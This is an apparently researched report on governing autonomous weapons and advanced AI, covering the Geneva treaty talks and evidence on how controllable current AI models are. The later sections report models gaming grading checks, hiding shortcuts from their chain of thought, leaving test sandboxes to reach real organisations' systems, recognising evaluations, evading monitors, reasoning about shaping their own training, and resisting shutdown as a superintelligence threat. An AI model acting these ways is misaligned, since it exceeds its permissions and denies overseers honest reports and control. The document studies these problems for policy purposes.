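Paid players are a rough substitute for states. They risk small sums for an hour or two, on their own behalf, while a government has expert advisers, years to negotiate, and voters or rival factions to satisfy. States can also inspect one another and retaliate elsewhere, which should make cooperation easier than in the laboratory. But an experimenter can tell players that the threshold exists and that the loss is certain if they miss it, and governments have no such authority to tell them this about AI. Comparing versions of the game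 is therefore more informative than the success rate in any one of them, because similar people with similar incentives cooperated or failed depending on how precisely they knew where the danger began.

The experiments also gave everyone in a group the same information, so they tested shared uncertainty, which is easier to overcome than disagreement. Two governments that both think the threshold is between 50 and 150 can agree on how much research it would take to narrow the range. But if one of them doubts the threshold exists, it has little reason to pay for that research or wait for the results.

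## The proposed rule against unpredictable autonomous weapons

Governments disagree about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, but autonomous weapons are already in service. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed these weapons for more than a decade, so they have had time to draft a legal rule. Their expert group adopted a text by consensus in September 2026, but two months later the same states could not agree to negotiate a treaty.

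### The clause and what happened to it

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS forbids using autonomous weapons unless their effects in attack can be anticipated and limited "as required by IHL in the circumstances of their use". Most of this requirement comes from the 1977 rule on indiscriminate attacks, which already covers effects that cannot be limited as the law requires. The draft adds the word "anticipated", so an army would also have to foresee a weapon's effects, even if it could limit them without doing so, for example by giving the weapon very little fuel.

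The phrase about circumstances makes this rule depend on where and how an army uses the weapon, whereas the preceding paragraph bans inherently indiscriminate autonomous weapons "in all circumstances". An army might lawfully send a drone over an empty desert but break the rule by sending the same drone over a market.

The clause is more informative than the group's main conclusion in 2023, that states must not use these weapons if the weapons are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law". *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles*, a commentary by the British campaign group Article 36, calls that wording circular. The newer clause still relies on international humanitarian law to determine how much a user must anticipate, but it at least identifies what can make the weapon unlawful.

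The July 2026 draft of the final report kept the clause as paragraph 32, according to the ICRC. The clause was probably still there when the group adopted the report on 4 September. Hours before the adoption, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among those that used the word "must", according to a United Nations transcript. France said afterwards that the report contained clear prohibitions.

Another paragraph of the July draft asked states to ensure that the functions which identify, select and attack targets were adequately predictable and reliable, but this requirement was dropped. American and Russian diplomats had the words "predictable and reliable" deleted in the last 15 hours of the talks, according to Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, which relays a Washington Post report based on anonymous sources. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, an account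 of the same report by China's state news agency, adds that they removed references to ethics and to human review of targets before a strike. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. Austria gave a similar account in public, complaining that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

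France listed other gaps, including the lack of limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. The December draft had contained such a limit and specifically mentioned real-time machine learning. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the final report as "significantly watered down".

The deletions leave most of the burden on the commander. If the clause survived, a commander must be able to anticipate what the weapon will do, but engineers are under less pressure to build a predictable one. According to the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, the report still requires that people be able to understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

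### The Red Cross's reasoning

The ICRC makes the fullest legal case for the clause, starting with how these weapons work. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then search for anything that matches a target profile, such as the shape of a tank or the radar signal of a ship. So the person doesn't choose exactly what the weapon will strike, or where or when.

IHL still requires a human being to judge whether each attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the ICRC thinks that the attack begins at activation and that the commander must make this judgement then. (The rules on landmines similarly apply from the moment a soldier lays the mine.) The commander must consider every strike the weapon might make anywhere in its area while it is active, and allow for foreseeable changes during that time.

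To do this, the commander has to know what could trigger the weapon. This may be impossible if its software is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but can't work out how it gets from one to the other. It is even harder if the software keeps learning after launch, because it is then no longer quite the same software that the army tested. The ICRC compares using such a system to "blind firing", which breaks the law even if a bullet happens to hit an enemy.

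The comparison to a soldier firing blindly fits an untested weapon better than one that is merely hard to explain. If an opaque system has picked the right target in 995 of 1,000 realistic trials, its user knows far more than that soldier does. Similarly, doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. But the ICRC has a practical reason for wanting explanations as well as good results. Without knowing how a weapon works, a user can't tell when the conditions of a battle have made the test results irrelevant. A pilot who knows that a bomb follows a laser, for example, also knows that smoke may defeat it.

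The ICRC proposes two bans, one on autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain, and one on those designed or used to target people directly. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, has called for much the same bans, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026).

The ban on targeting people addresses the unpredictability of human behaviour more than that of machines. An autonomous weapon could work exactly as designed and still kill a soldier who was trying to surrender. To a sensor, a man laying down his rifle may look much like a man raising it to fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, crawl or wave incoherently, and the law protects him from the moment he can no longer defend himself. The legal scholar Hitoshi Nasu, whom the ICRC quotes, argues that deploying autonomous weapons that cannot recognise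 and spare such people would violate the rule against orders to leave no survivors.

The ICRC also states that only humans can reliably judge the context of such gestures. This is partly a claim about technology and could become false as image recognition improves. The legal problem would then be smaller, but better sensors would not address the ICRC's ethical objections to machines that kill people.

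The ICRC wants to restrict all other autonomous weapons. It would require human supervision and limit the area, duration and scale of their use. Armies could use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and only where no civilians are present. Where necessary, the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves.

The December draft contained several of these limits as recommendations. By July the draft no longer restricted targets to objects that are military by nature, and it did not ban targeting people. In August the ICRC asked for both the restriction and the ban, but still considered the draft a strong enough basis for negotiations.

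### How limits restore control

To see what the limits do, suppose a loitering munition with one warhead searches an area and dives onto the first object that matches its target profile. It always recognises its real target, but it mistakes one in every thousand civilian objects for that target, and it encounters objects in random order.

When the munition searches open sea with one enemy warship and two fishing boats, it almost always hits the warship. Each fishing boat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the profile and an even chance of being checked before the warship, so the munition hits a fishing boat about once in 1,000 launches.

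Over a town with one enemy truck and 2,000 civilian vehicles, about two civilian vehicles will match on average. The chance of hitting the real target is [1 − (1 − *q*)^(*n* + 1)] / [(*n* + 1)*q*], where *n* is the number of civilian objects and *q* is the error rate. This comes to 43%, so the munition hits a civilian vehicle in 57% of launches, although its sensor is as accurate as it was at sea.

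| Where it searches | Target | Civilian objects | Error rate per object | Chance of hitting a civilian object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | Warship | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Whole town | Truck | 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 57% |
| One street | Truck | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| Whole town | Tank | 2,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

Limiting the area reduces the number of civilian objects the weapon meets. Limiting the target type reduces the error rate, because a tank looks less like a family car than a truck does. In this example, searching one street instead of the whole town makes the same difference as targeting a tank instead of a truck. The ICRC likewise contrasts submarines, whose signature a merchant ship is unlikely to match, with utility trucks, which fleeing civilians also drive.

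Time limits matter most when the target has left the area. Suppose the truck drives away before the munition reaches the street, and ten new civilian vehicles pass through every minute. After five minutes the munition has examined 70 vehicles, and the chance that it has attacked one of them is about 7%. After half an hour it has examined 320, and the chance has risen to 27%. A long search also makes the commander's original legal judgement less reliable, because a vehicle, like the ICRC's bus, may return to civilian use.

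A cap on the number of engagements limits how much harm an undiscovered fault can do before a person has looked at the results, but it doesn't make any single strike more accurate.

These limits make autonomy less useful to the army. To restrict the search to one street, the commander must already know which street the truck is in, and then an ordinary guided missile might work as well. The limits are less of a problem for a navy, because it can often find an area of sea with few civilian ships.

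An army could use even a very unpredictable weapon over an empty sea without endangering civilians, because there would be no civilian objects to hit. The Geneva clause might allow this because it depends on the circumstances of use. The ICRC would still ban the weapon because of its design. Its position makes more sense if the unpredictable software also controls where the weapon flies and whether it obeys an order to stop. A drone's fuel supply limits its range whatever its software does, but a boundary programmed into the software holds only if the software works. The commander may also be wrong that the sea is empty.

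### Evidence on reliability

Armies publish few error rates for autonomous weapons, but the record of the American Patriot air-defence system in Iraq in 2003 is among the better documented. The Patriot can identify and engage incoming missiles automatically while a crew supervises. According to a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success. They also shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen.

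Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, and Patriot batteries mistakenly shot down two of the aircraft. That is only about one error per 20,000 sorties, though many of those aircraft never flew near a Patriot. But two of the eleven missiles and aircraft that the batteries are thought to have hit were friendly. The two rates differ for the same reason that the sea and the town do. There were many friendly aircraft in the sky and very few enemy missiles.

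Human supervision did not prevent the mistakes. The task force found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. The December draft from Geneva asked states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. The human supervision that the ICRC would require therefore offers less protection than it seems to if the supervisor has a minute to decide and has learned that the machine is usually right.

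The Patriot's software was also explainable. British investigators found that it had mistaken the Tornado for a missile that homes in on radar, partly because its criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. So an explainable system can still surprise its users in battle. But because investigators could explain the error, engineers knew what to fix, which might not be true of a system that had learned its own criteria.

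To be 95% confident that a new weapon's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error, since 0.999^3,000 is about 5%. For 1 in 100,000, about 300,000 are needed. The result holds only if battle conditions resemble those in the trials and nobody has changed the software. Simulations can easily run that many trials, but they include only the decoys and weather that their designers thought of.

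The ICRC also notes that reliability depends on several parts of the weapon. The profile must describe lawful targets, the sensor must detect the right features, the software must interpret them correctly, and the warhead must hit what the software selected. If each of these works 99% of the time and their failures are independent, all four work together only about 96% of the time. Good image-recognition results are therefore weak evidence that the whole weapon is reliable.

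### Objections to the rule

Russia sees no need for a new rule. Its delegate said in September 2026 that international humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI and that there were no convincing arguments for extra restrictions, according to a United Nations transcript. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, similarly argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that the ordinary rules on attacks can determine when armies may use them.

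The ICRC accepts much of this. It thinks the law already forbids unpredictable autonomous weapons, and it wants a treaty partly so that developers and commanders know what that prohibition means in practice. Austria worries that without a treaty, every country will interpret the law in its own way.

Türkiye's statement before the adoption suggests that this worry is justified. Türkiye accepted the paragraphs that use "must" only as a reflection of each state's existing obligations, and declined to acknowledge them as settled customary law. It has not joined Additional Protocol I, the source of the 1977 rule, and is a major producer of military drones. If such a country doubts how far the rule binds it, a treaty would add to existing law, at least for the countries that joined.

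Other delegations have objected that predictability is a matter of degree. One told the group that the legal standard is "prospective and not of perfect prediction", according to a United Nations transcript. In another transcript, a delegation says a system needs only to be "sufficiently or adequately" predictable and explainable to inform human judgement. Even the ICRC asks only for sufficient understanding, so the objection is weaker than it would be against a rule that demanded certainty. IHL already relies on similarly inexact terms. It forbids attacks that would cause "excessive" civilian harm, and no treaty quantifies "excessive".

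The difficulty is that the army that wants to use the weapon will usually decide what is sufficient, and the rest of the world will see only the results. An agreed test would help, but there isn't one. The chair told the group that questions remained about the scope and method of testing, according to a United Nations transcript. Delegations disagreed even over whether simulations had to be "realistic".

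States were able to agree on failure rates for self-destructing mines because a fuse fails at roughly the same rate wherever the mine lies. A single number would not work for autonomous weapons, since in the example above an error rate of 1 in 1,000 was very good at sea and hopeless in the town. States might instead agree on how to test the weapons, such as how many trials to run, which decoys to include and who should observe. Each army would then have to justify using the weapon in a particular place with results from a test that other governments would recognise as fair.

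People are unpredictable too. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. If the law tolerates soldiers who panic, misread a screen or take revenge, it may seem unfair to forbid a machine that makes mistakes less often.

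But a commander doesn't need to foresee everything a soldier will do, because the soldier also has legal duties. A soldier who sees a white flag must stop firing, whatever the order was. The December draft stated that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". When a commander sends a machine instead, nobody at the scene has a duty to reconsider, so the commander has to anticipate decisions that a soldier could have made on the spot. This justifies asking for machines to be more predictable than soldiers even if they make fewer mistakes on average, but it doesn't justify ignoring a large difference in civilian deaths.

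Some people expect such a difference. Russia has argued that autonomous weapons can reduce harm in war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually behave better than soldiers, because a robot needn't shoot first to protect itself and doesn't act out of anger or fear. India is concerned that new rules might stigmatise the technology or obstruct legitimate research.

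The Geneva clause is compatible with most of this. To show that a weapon will spare civilians, its supporters need evidence of how it performs in the conditions where armies will use it. The same evidence lets a commander anticipate the weapon's effects well enough to meet the clause. The conflict with the ICRC's proposal is sharper, because the proposal would also ban weapons that people cannot explain. If an opaque weapon had killed half as many civilians as the alternatives in several wars, such a ban could lead to more deaths. No autonomous weapon has such a record yet, and the ICRC thinks weapons bans work best when states adopt them early, so both sides would give something up by waiting for the evidence.

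### The November 2026 conference

The September report went to a conference of all 128 parties to the CCW that opened in Geneva on 16 November. Support for negotiations had been growing. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. In October, 50 states led by Ireland proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of Guardian reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding treaty within a year.

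The CCW works by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the proposed task shrank. (Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty.)

| When | What the proposal asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify existing law |
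| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| 3:30 on Saturday | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

States adopted the last version before dawn on 21 November. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), they have until 2028 to work on it and left open whether the result will be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could take a more pessimistic view. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations to begin in 2026.

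Russia reportedly objected to both the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Its delegates said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. In September the Russian delegate had said that the expert group should remain a forum for discussion and that each state should decide how to keep control of its own weapons. Yet Russia had joined the consensus on the September report, which contained prohibitions. Its objections are consistent with joining that consensus if it regards the report as a non-binding description of existing law, but its position leaves little prospect of a binding ban on unpredictable weapons.

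The United States was more willing to continue technical work. In September it praised the report, asked for a multi-year mandate, and suggested voluntary exchanges about national practice and subgroups on legal and technical questions. The Guardian reported that it largely prefers to let each state impose its own controls. The effect of those controls is uncertain. In June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Several provisions of that directive resemble ones that American diplomats helped remove from the Geneva text. By late September, the government had not published a new version of the directive.

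China's position was less clear. Its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" for new technologies within the CCW and asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate, but did not say in that statement whether the rules should be binding. Such a mandate would need Russia's agreement, so China could support new rules in principle without having to decide on a particular ban.

Supporters of a treaty disagree about what to do next. Austria warned in September that another mandate for discussion would not resolve anything. After the conference, Løvold argued that states would have to pursue a treaty outside the CCW, as Canada did with landmines. South Africa also wants negotiations but had cautioned against moving them outside the CCW, because splitting the discussions between forums could deepen divisions. A separate treaty could restore the predictability requirement and add the ICRC's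 limits without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.

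## How predictable and controllable advanced AI is

A commander can estimate how many civilian vehicles a drone might mistake for tanks, but nobody can make a comparable estimate for a general-purpose AI model, because its users keep giving it new kinds of work. Whether the argument for banning weapons with uncontrollable effects applies to such a model depends on how well its developers can predict what it will do in situations they haven't tested, and on whether they can stop it when their predictions are wrong.

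### Learned behaviour

Programmers wrote the Patriot's criteria for recognising a missile. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no such list of criteria that people can read. Its developers train it on huge amounts of text, and the training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the next word well. The developers choose the text and the size of the model but not the numbers, and they can't yet use the numbers to predict what the model will do in a new situation.

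Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. If the score depends on whether a program passes a set of checks, a model that rigs the checks scores as well as one that writes a good program, so training can strengthen the rigging.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training accident at Google. Engineers meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but the penalty also applied to its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. This partly taught the model not to mention its shortcuts. Shortcuts that it openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

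Testing can find some of these surprises, but it covers few situations. Suppose a model does something seriously harmful once in every million tasks. Developers who try it on 10,000 tasks have about a 1% chance of seeing the harmful behavior. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, the behavior occurs about ten times a day. Developers can improve their chances of seeing it by building tests designed to trigger harmful behavior, but they can only include triggers they have thought of.

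### Failures during testing in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, which makes Claude, then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic, describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

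Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Dividing the four cases by 481 million would not give a failure rate, because the model probably had no chance to attack anyone in most of those transcripts. Only about 2% of them contained enough signs of internet access for a closer look.

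The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, produced a more useful rate by accident. In July it asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as it normally did then, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%). With so few runs, the true rate in that setting could be between about 11% and 35%, and the result is weak evidence about ordinary use.

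The failures were hard to foresee from the model's earlier results. In pre-release tests, Anthropic had found Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In September, after the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low, citing uncertainty.

AISI researchers then recreated the test in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so knowing that the targets were real might not have stopped it. Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently.

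Anthropic's next models did much better on a related measure. Its testers put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's results as reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

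The thirteenfold fall within months is impressive but may not be a trend. The earlier Claude Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%, so Mythos 5.2, at 3.1%, hardly improved on it, and Mythos 5 may have been an unusually bad model to start from. The 3.1% rate also comes from scenarios designed to tempt the model, so it is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5.2 would leave its sandbox in ordinary tasks.

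### Models that recognise tests

Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved well partly because it suspected it was being tested. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, it considered whether it was under evaluation, according to ifeng.com's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. But it may have considered the possibility without believing it, and a model could notice a test and behave no differently.

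Anthropic used a narrower measure. Investigators examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating the situation as a test, and a judge scored whether this had shaped a real choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

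An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 2% of the situations it classifies as tests and 20% of those it classifies as real use. If it classifies 96% of test runs as tests, testers will measure a rate of 2.7%. If it classifies only 10% of its real work as tests, it will break the rules in about 18% of that work, nearly seven times the measured rate.

Laboratory tests can also exaggerate the danger a model poses outside the laboratory. This will happen in some cases if Mythos 5 attacked real people partly because it took them for simulated ones, since suspecting a test would then have made its behaviour worse. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to count such results as important evidence, because a model that wrongly decides its victims are simulated is dangerous whatever its reasons.

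Monitoring after release could make up for weak tests. Companies commonly have one AI model monitor another's actions and chain of thought. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al.) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how this oversight was likely to erode unless developers intervened. By December, AISI had tested more models, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties this oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

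One such property is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working. The best model AISI had tested before could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when told to, and they more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions.

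OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) concludes that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It found that better underlying models reason better without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they do write, though it calls its measures of both imperfect proxies.

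A model that could tell when it was being trained might try to influence how training changes it. During standard evaluations of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, researchers at the safety lab Apollo Research noticed that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, write that it seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. They worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training was over. They think the habit probably grew out of the model's efforts to earn reward during reinforcement learning, so it would be another behavior that nobody intended to teach.

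### Simulated military crises

None of these tests involves a war. Other researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries, where the choices are closer to those an AI adviser to a government might influence.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports on simulations run with five language models. In each simulation, one model played eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to launching a nuclear attack. Some simulations began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to start arms races even from a peaceful beginning. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow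 instructions or avoid harm, so this training appears to have made the other models less violent.

All those models are now obsolete. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer but no longer the best available. They played opposing leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, although all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, even when it was losing.

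Payne's games began as nuclear crises between two armed rivals, while the earlier games had eight countries and many peaceful options. The 95% rate in Payne's games and the "rare" rate in the earlier ones therefore measure different things, and the gap between them does not show that newer models are more warlike.

Payne found that GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. Anyone who tested it only without a deadline would have thought it cautious. Real crises often have deadlines, and a military might not think to include one in its tests.

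People also behave differently in games because nobody dies, so comparing models with human players is more informative than looking at the raw rates. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The experts and the models broadly agreed, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices changed significantly with details of the scenario. Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. A government that used such a model to predict how a particular rival would react could be badly misled.

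No government is publicly known to have handed such decisions to a language model, so the simulations are better evidence about models that advise officials. An official with a few minutes to decide may rely heavily on a model's recommendation, and these experiments suggest that the recommendation could depend on features of the situation that the model's designers never thought to vary.

### Whether engineers can solve the problem

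The optimistic reading of these results is that controlling AI is an engineering problem, unlike controlling the spread of smallpox. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 often left its sandbox, but the company's next models rarely did. Developers can keep fixing the faults they find, as aircraft makers do after crashes.

Developers also still find the faults. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that current models seem relatively bad at hiding what they do, and that the recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and written reasoning. In an OpenAI case that Rein links to, a monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. (OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours, which would have been far too slow against something like NotPetya.)

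The misbehaviour has mostly looked like overeagerness to complete a task rather than resistance to human control. In its September assessment, Anthropic wrote that its monitors caught problems in fewer than 0.01% of the Mythos 5.1 outputs they checked, and that the model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Google found that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

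Pessimists accept most of this but doubt that it will last. Suppose experts think a model is equally likely to be safe or to have a dangerous hidden flaw, and a safe model always passes their tests. If a flawed model passes only 5% of the time, a pass cuts the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 5%. If the flawed model can recognise the tests and passes 90% of the time, a pass cuts the chance only to about 47%, so the experts learn almost nothing from the same tests. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, makes a related point about the months after the summer's incidents, when companies quickly tightened containment but their ability to detect a loss of control had not kept up.

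Small failure rates also matter more when a failure can't be undone. A model with a 3.1% chance of a serious violation on each occasion has about an even chance of at least one in 22 occasions. Airlines and their regulators could learn from crashes because everyone else survived each one. People would also survive to learn from some AI failures, including all of those in 2026, but not from the failures that the self-interest route is about.

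The number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. If the rate falls thirteenfold while companies give their models twenty times as many chances to misbehave, failures rise by about half. Each failure may also do more damage, since a more capable model can do more before anyone stops it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment as "very unlikely". But it acknowledges among its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. Ratings like "very unlikely" are judgements, and outsiders have had little chance to check them. METR, an independent evaluator, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in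 Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked from the report alone and that Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. They expect better terms in future. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment is still low.

The evidence favours the optimists' view that engineers can correct a known fault in today's models, but also the pessimists' view that engineers cannot be confident that no serious fault remains. Being able to correct known faults would be enough for a drone over an empty sea, but confidence that no serious fault remains matters more for a system that could end a state's ability to correct it. That confidence is getting harder to establish.

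### Unreleased models

The published results mostly describe models that companies have chosen to release. Mills (2026) describes stronger, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. Mills reports that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. The sources say that rapid advances in reasoning have made the models difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or written misleading cover stories for it. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

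The companies didn't dispute that the problem is serious. An OpenAI spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins during training. It added that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and pointed to delays it had accepted in training a recent model to improve security.

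The sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can examine the models. Worried employees may also be more willing than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. Even so, the sources are familiar with the companies' internal debates, and their account fits the weakening AISI measured in the models it could test. Their account also implies that public measurements lag behind, so a government that relied on those measurements would be judging the risk from weaker systems than the ones it most needed to know about.

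### What this implies for superintelligence

Mills reports that the companies' internal models do not yet far surpass human intellect in virtually every field, so nobody has tested a superintelligence. Today's results are still relevant to how developers might build one. Even without assuming malice, developers who use similar training should expect it to produce some behaviour they didn't intend, and should expect the system to recognise many of their tests.

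It is much less certain that present methods of control would work on such a system. People and weaker AI models can now usually understand what a model did once they look. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". That prediction may hold for some tasks and not others. An unreleased version of Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years, and people can check a proof even if they could never have found it. They have no comparable way to check a long-term economic plan or advice on how to treat a nuclear rival. Developers might keep control of a superintelligence by giving it only work that they can verify, but they would give up much of its value.

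These rates also don't give us *p* in the two-state model, the chance that a state that builds the system will lose control of it. The 3.1% comes from a weakened sandbox and the 21% from a single cybersecurity exercise, and we can't calculate from either one the probability of a catastrophe with a different and far more capable system. Two governments could study the same figures and reasonably choose very different values of *p*, and it takes only one government choosing a low value to start a race.

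## Proposals to prohibit or slow strategic AI

Nobody yet knows how likely a state would be to lose control of a superintelligence. Some people think governments should ban it anyway, because the state that built it would be among its first victims. Others would slow its development instead, or keep people in charge of particular decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons.

### The self-interest case for a ban

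*The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* is a guest commentary by Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, for the London defence think tank RUSI. Browne argues that no state has an interest in anyone developing "a technology that no one can control", so in principle every government should be able to agree to prohibit it. He expects that a superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, would improve itself, copy itself and resist its owner's attempts to switch it off, leaving its owner as helpless as everyone else.

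Browne recalls the first atomic test rather than a past treaty. Before the test, physicists calculated that it was extremely unlikely to set fire to the atmosphere. Browne writes that AI scientists are now telling governments the opposite, that they see no means of controlling a system more intelligent than people. But nobody has an equivalent calculation for superintelligence that shows either safety or disaster.

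Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, are much more certain. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the book's website, concludes that a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat on a treaty and would help enforce it.

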